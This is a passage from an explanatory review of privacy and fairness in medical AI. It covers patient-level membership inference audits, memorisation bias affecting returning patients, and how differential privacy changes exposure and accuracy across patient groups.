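The privacy risk falls mostly on patients with unusual records, many of whom belong to groups that are rare in the training data. Some studies suggest that these groups also lose the most accuracy when a hospital trains a network privately, but the evidence for this is more limited and partly contradictory. Patients whose records were used for training face a further risk if they return to the hospital, because a network that learned from their old records can be more likely to miss a new disease.

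### An audit of individual patients

Knolle and colleagues measured membership inference patient by patient in seven medical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Retinal images | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
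| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset they trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the patients. For any given patient, 100 networks had therefore learned from that patient's records and 100 had not. The researchers compared how confident the two groups of networks were about each record and calculated the attack's AUROC for that record as

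$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's confidence on a log-odds scale, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the networks trained on a record give the right answer an average log-odds of 2 (88%), those trained without it give an average of 1 (73%), and both standard deviations are 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.92.

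A patient's score is the highest AUROC among their records, because an attacker who recognises one record knows that the patient was in the training set. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, so patients with many records look slightly more exposed than they are. With 200 networks, a single record's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 near 0.5, which is too small to produce scores close to 1.

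The attack's average success was close to guessing in these tests. But in every dataset it worked much better on a small group of patients, and on some patients it was almost perfect. The usual remedy for misleading averages is to measure average success at a very low false positive rate, but this did not reveal these patients either.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with only part of a patient's record. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, complaints and vital signs. In the heart recordings, one of the 12 signals in an ECG was enough to expose some patients.

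Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray networks that anyone can download. They used a newer attack that needs only one reference model, which they took from the same public library, so they didn't have to train any models. The attack's AUROC was 0.61 against the network trained on CheXpert and 0.65 against the one trained on MIMIC-CXR. The members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals rather than recognition of individual patients. A real attacker would often face the same mixture, but these figures can't be compared with the averages from the main experiment.

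### Larger networks and larger images

The main experiment used small networks (about 1.5 million weights) and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers also tried more powerful networks on the skin photographs and counted the images for which the attack's AUROC was at least 0.95.

| Network | Image size in pixels | Share with an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
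| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to the networks' capacity, or how much detail they can learn. But the last two rows are for the same transformer design, so the final hundredfold increase came with larger images rather than a larger network. Hospitals usually train on images far larger than 128 × 128 pixels, so their patients could be more exposed than this experiment suggests.

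The more powerful networks also diagnosed skin conditions much better. Knolle and colleagues cite a theory that explains why accuracy and privacy risk rise together. If a dataset contains many rare types of case, a network has to learn individual examples of them to do well on new patients. They conclude that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

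On CheXpert, more powerful networks again exposed more patients, although attacks succeeded less often overall. The transformers there diagnosed less well than the convolutional networks, so a hospital that chose one would have increased the risk without helping its patients. Knolle and colleagues advise developers to check whether a larger network's extra performance is worth having.

### Who is most exposed?

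To compare groups, the researchers took the 1% of records with the highest attack AUROC in each dataset and checked which patients they came from. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of each group's records in this top 1%. If risk were equal across groups, every figure in that column would be 1%.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the most exposed records | Share of the group's records |
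|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Black patients | 31% above expected | 1.3% |
| Emergency department | Patients with Medicaid insurance | 126% above expected | 2.3% |
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | 18% above expected | 1.2% |
| Mammograms | Benign finding | 60% above expected | 1.6% |
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious of cancer | 1,179% above expected | 12.8% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 90% above expected | 1.9% |
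| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 755% above expected | 8.6% |

The result for suspicious mammograms is striking because these networks predicted breast density and never received tumour labels. Most mammograms in the dataset show healthy breasts, so suspicious ones look unusual, and the networks apparently learned them individually.

Groups that supplied less than a fifth of a dataset's records accounted for most of the large excesses in risk. The link between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so size explains at most part of the pattern. Some of the characteristics compared are also related. For example, breast density differs between racial groups, which makes the mammogram results by race hard to interpret.

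These figures rank patients within one dataset and don't measure harm, which depends on what membership in that dataset reveals.

### One record or the whole patient?

Knolle and colleagues then trained networks on the heart recordings and the mammograms with differential privacy. Smaller values of ε reduced the attack's success for all patients, including the most exposed. The researchers plot the diagnostic accuracy of these private networks but don't list the figures. Without privacy, the small networks had an AUROC of 0.916 on the heart recordings and 0.936 on the mammograms. The researchers tuned the private training only at ε = 100 and reused those settings for smaller values, so better tuning would probably reduce the accuracy loss.

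At ε = 1, the attack's AUROC for some patients exceeded the limit that the differential privacy guarantee sets for a single record. This did not violate the guarantee, because the limit did not apply to patients with several records.

When differential privacy is applied to each record, its guarantee is weaker for patients with more records. As a simplified example, suppose a hospital releases one result with Gaussian noise that gives exactly ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 for each record. The highest AUROC an inference attack can reach is then about 0.58 for a patient with one record, 0.78 for a patient with four, and more than 0.99 for a patient with 18. The women in the mammogram dataset had more than 18 images each on average, whereas most patients in the ECG dataset had only one recording.

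Some of the excess at ε = 1 may be measurement error, since the limit there is close to 0.5 and each patient's score is the highest of several estimates. At larger values of ε the limit is much looser, so scores below it are weak evidence that a record-level guarantee is enough. Knolle and colleagues conclude that protecting every patient from membership inference requires a patient-level guarantee.

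### When a training patient returns

The patients whose data train a network are often the same people it later diagnoses. Germany's breast screening programme, for instance, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, September 2026) studies how this overlap affects the diagnoses.

Suppose a woman's three normal ECGs were in the training data, and she returns years later with a heart attack. Her new ECG resembles her old ones in ways unrelated to disease. A network that learned to associate those features with a healthy heart may give the heart attack a probability of 45%, while an otherwise identical network trained without her records gives it 55%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, only the second network raises the alarm. Researchers have called this shift towards a patient's earlier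 state of health memorisation bias.

They looked for it in two sets of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. The largest, the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, supplied 10.5 million recordings from 1.8 million patients. The researchers divided each returning patient's records into earlier and later ones, and trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each later record, they compared the predictions of the 100 models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of the 100 that were not.

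All four datasets contained later records for which the two groups of predictions differed significantly. When the researchers divided the models at random instead, they found no such records. Most of the shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. On the largest dataset, the bias generally became weaker and rarer with time, but some predictions still shifted for records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

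The type of model made a large difference on the emergency department data:

| Model | AUROC on new patients | Later records affected | Training records affected | Largest shift on a later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 2.25% | 93.5% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 0.12% | 3.6% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.04% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |

The neural network was as accurate as the random forest but affected about one-eighteenth as many later records. A hospital could therefore avoid most of the bias on these data without losing accuracy by choosing the neural network.

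### Missed diagnoses

The researchers next simulated a clinic that used these models. When patients returned with a condition that none of their training records showed, models trained on those records detected it significantly less often than models trained without them. When patients returned in the same state of health as before, the models trained on their records had higher sensitivity and specificity.

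The comparison covered only records on which the researchers had already detected the bias, so it does not measure the loss of sensitivity for returning patients in general. They had also divided the records in a way that made new conditions more common than in ordinary practice, and even so the number of missed diagnoses was modest. No doctor checked the models' answers. The study provides good evidence that the effect exists and of its direction, but it doesn't show how often the effect would harm a patient.

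Most returning patients have no new disease, which can hide the problem in a clinical trial. If a trial tested a network on the same patients it was trained on and counted all visits together, the better results on unchanged patients could outweigh the missed new conditions. The network would then look more accurate than it is for people who have just fallen ill.

A hospital can't easily exclude the patients in a training set from AI-assisted diagnosis, because it normally removes their names before training. Keeping a list of those patients would solve this but would itself reveal who was in the set. Hospitals could use membership inference to find the patients a network has memorised, but testing each patient reliably takes a lot of computing, and any patient the test misses stays at risk. As training sets grow to cover most of a population, excluding everyone in them would leave few people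 to diagnose.

### What private training changes for returning patients

The researchers tested whether differential privacy reduces memorisation bias on both ECG datasets, with ε set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They compared a privacy guarantee for each recording with a guarantee for each patient. For the per-patient guarantee, they kept only each patient's most recent training recording.

The record-level guarantee reduced but did not remove the bias. A substantial share of later recordings still showed significant shifts at ε = 1, and the largest shifts exceeded 40 percentage points at the loosest budgets. With the patient-level guarantee, the researchers found no affected later recordings in the larger dataset at any budget. In the smaller dataset, they found none at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and two at ε = 1,000.

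An ε of 1,000 guarantees practically nothing, so the formal guarantee cannot explain the result at that budget. Clipping and light noise probably helped, as they did against image reconstruction. Keeping one recording per patient may also have helped, because a network trained on ten similar ECGs from one person has more opportunity to learn that person's features.

Stronger privacy lowered diagnostic accuracy on new patients, but Knolle and colleagues think their experiment overstates the drop. They discarded about 70% of the recordings in each training set, shrinking one from 475,512 to 146,332 and the other from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. They also tuned the training settings only at ε = 100. A hospital could keep all the recordings and still limit each patient's total influence by averaging that patient's gradients and clipping the average.

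These results suggest that private training, usually thought to reduce accuracy, could improve the chance of a correct diagnosis for a patient whose data was used in training and who returns with a new disease, because the network memorises less. But the experiment measured how much private training reduced the bias, not whether it helped returning patients overall. A private network that is less accurate for everyone could still miss more new conditions than a biased non-private one.

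A patient-level guarantee is also weaker for someone listed twice in a hospital's database under different numbers, because the calculation counts them as two patients. Similar records from close relatives, such as genetic data, weaken the protection too.

### Why rare groups may lose more accuracy

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns, citing Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019), that clipping and noise can harm rare populations most. Clipping shortens the long gradients that poorly learned cases produce, and cases from rare groups are often poorly learned.

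Noise can also harm performance on rare conditions more than on common ones. Suppose a batch of 1,000 X-rays includes ten from patients with a rare condition. If each X-ray's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of C, those ten gradients add up to a length of at most 10C, compared with 990C for the rest, while the noise is the same for both. The noise can therefore stop the network from learning about the rare condition long before it affects performance on common ones.

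*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports, from theory and experiments, that smaller groups are more exposed to membership inference, and that differential privacy reliably reduces this exposure but can severely lower accuracy for the same groups. If this holds in medicine, the patients who most need the protection would also lose the most diagnostic accuracy.

A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that differential privacy does not necessarily worsen disparities. If private training lowers overall accuracy only slightly, large losses are possible only in small groups, but the average can still hide them.

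There is little medical evidence on this question. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and list only five that examined fairness under differential privacy. One of the five generated artificial health records instead of diagnosing patients, and only one looked at race.

### Speech disorders

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed results by age in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*. They trained a network on recordings of 1,979 German speakers to distinguish healthy speech from speech affected by three conditions: dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (damage or malformation of the speech organs), and cleft lip and palate. They tested it on 860 other speakers.

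The network's accuracy was 99.1% without differential privacy, 95.3% at ε = 7.51 and, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, 88.3% at ε ≈ 0.9. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each age group lost.

| Condition and age | Training patients | Accuracy without privacy | Loss at ε = 7.51 | Loss at ε = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip and palate, under 15 | 290 | 99.8% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
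| Cleft lip and palate, 15 to 29 | 37 | 97.8% | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Dysarthria, 30 to 49 | 38 | 99.5% | 6.6 | 26.8 |
| Dysarthria, 50 to 69 | 95 | 99.0% | 5.6 | 24.3 |
| Dysarthria, 70 and over | 98 | 99.3% | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| Dysglossia, 30 to 49 | 58 | 99.1% | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| Dysglossia, 50 to 69 | 237 | 98.5% | 6.1 | 23.6 |
| Dysglossia, 70 and over | 78 | 99.1% | 4.8 | 18.6 |

At the looser privacy budget, the two smallest groups lost the most accuracy, as the theory predicts. Group size explains much less at the stricter budget. People aged 50 to 69 were by far the largest age group with dysglossia, but they lost more accuracy than either of the other two age groups.

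For cleft lip and palate, the gap between the two age groups grew as privacy loosened, from 3.4 points at ε = 0.87 to 8.7 at ε = 7.51, because the weaker noise benefited the children but hardly helped the teenagers and young adults. The older group in the test set included only 21 patients with this condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Accuracy differed little between women and men at moderate privacy budgets. At ε = 7.51, it was at most 1.9 points higher for women, compared with 1.1 points without differential privacy. At ε = 0.87, the gap widened to 6.5 points for speakers with dysarthria and reversed for healthy speakers, with accuracy 2.7 points lower for women.

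All these accuracies are hard to interpret because age differed between the groups in the dataset. Almost all the healthy speakers were under 30, while the patients with dysarthria and dysglossia were nearly all older. A network could therefore distinguish most of the healthy speakers from these patients by how old they sounded, without recognising a disorder. Some of the accuracy lost under private training may be lost because the network can no longer use age as well.

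Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested 100 Spanish speakers, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. Accuracy fell from 81.8% without differential privacy to 69.5% at ε = 7.42. After pretraining on 360 hours of healthy English speech, the private network reached 78.8% at the stricter ε of 4.39. This experiment used a small dataset rather than a small group within a large one, although they present it as evidence about under-represented groups. It does suggest that pretraining can help when there are few patients, even if the pretraining speech is in another language.

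### Contrast agents on CT scans

Kaess, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Fair and Private CT Contrast Agent Detection*, trained networks to recognise whether a patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes certain structures easier to see on a scan. Contrast changes a CT image so much that a diagnostic network can make mistakes if nobody has recorded its use. An error in detecting it can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis.

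Their private network was right for 97.4% of scans at ε = 8, compared with 99.5% for the non-private network listed by Mohammadi and colleagues. Strict privacy increased discrimination against under-represented groups. Even so, the private network was about five percentage points more accurate than an earlier published network, and fairer on every measure for race and sex. For age, it was fairer only with a looser privacy guarantee.

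A hospital that replaced the earlier network with the private one would have gained in accuracy, privacy and fairness by race and sex. The improvement came from a better design, which a hospital could also use without the noise, so private training may still reduce accuracy or fairness. But the comparison shows that the choice of network can affect fairness more than the choice to train privately.

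### Small groups or difficult cases?

Ziller (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argues that a group's accuracy loss depends on how difficult its cases are, not on how many of its members are in the training data. In his results, groups that a non-private network already diagnosed less well lost more accuracy as privacy became stricter. If he is right, hospitals preparing for private training would gain less than expected from collecting more records from a small group whose images are hard to read for another reason, such as other illnesses.

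His dissertation draws on the large German chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. In that study, the under-30s were the smallest age group but lost the least accuracy. The speech results fit both explanations, because young people with a cleft lip and palate, who lost the most accuracy at ε = 7.51, were both the smallest group and the one with the lowest accuracy before private training.

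The effects of difficulty and group size are hard to separate because a condition can be difficult for a network because the network was trained on few examples of it. An experiment could separate them by removing random patients from an easy group and measuring whether private training then harms that group more, but none of these medical studies did this.

A hospital that trains a network with differential privacy should therefore check both privacy and accuracy for each patient group. Knolle and colleagues measured exposure by group only in networks trained without differential privacy. The speech and X-ray studies measured accuracy by group in private networks but did not measure membership risk. It remains unknown whether, for example, private training would reduce accuracy more for women with suspicious mammograms, whom it protects, than for others.
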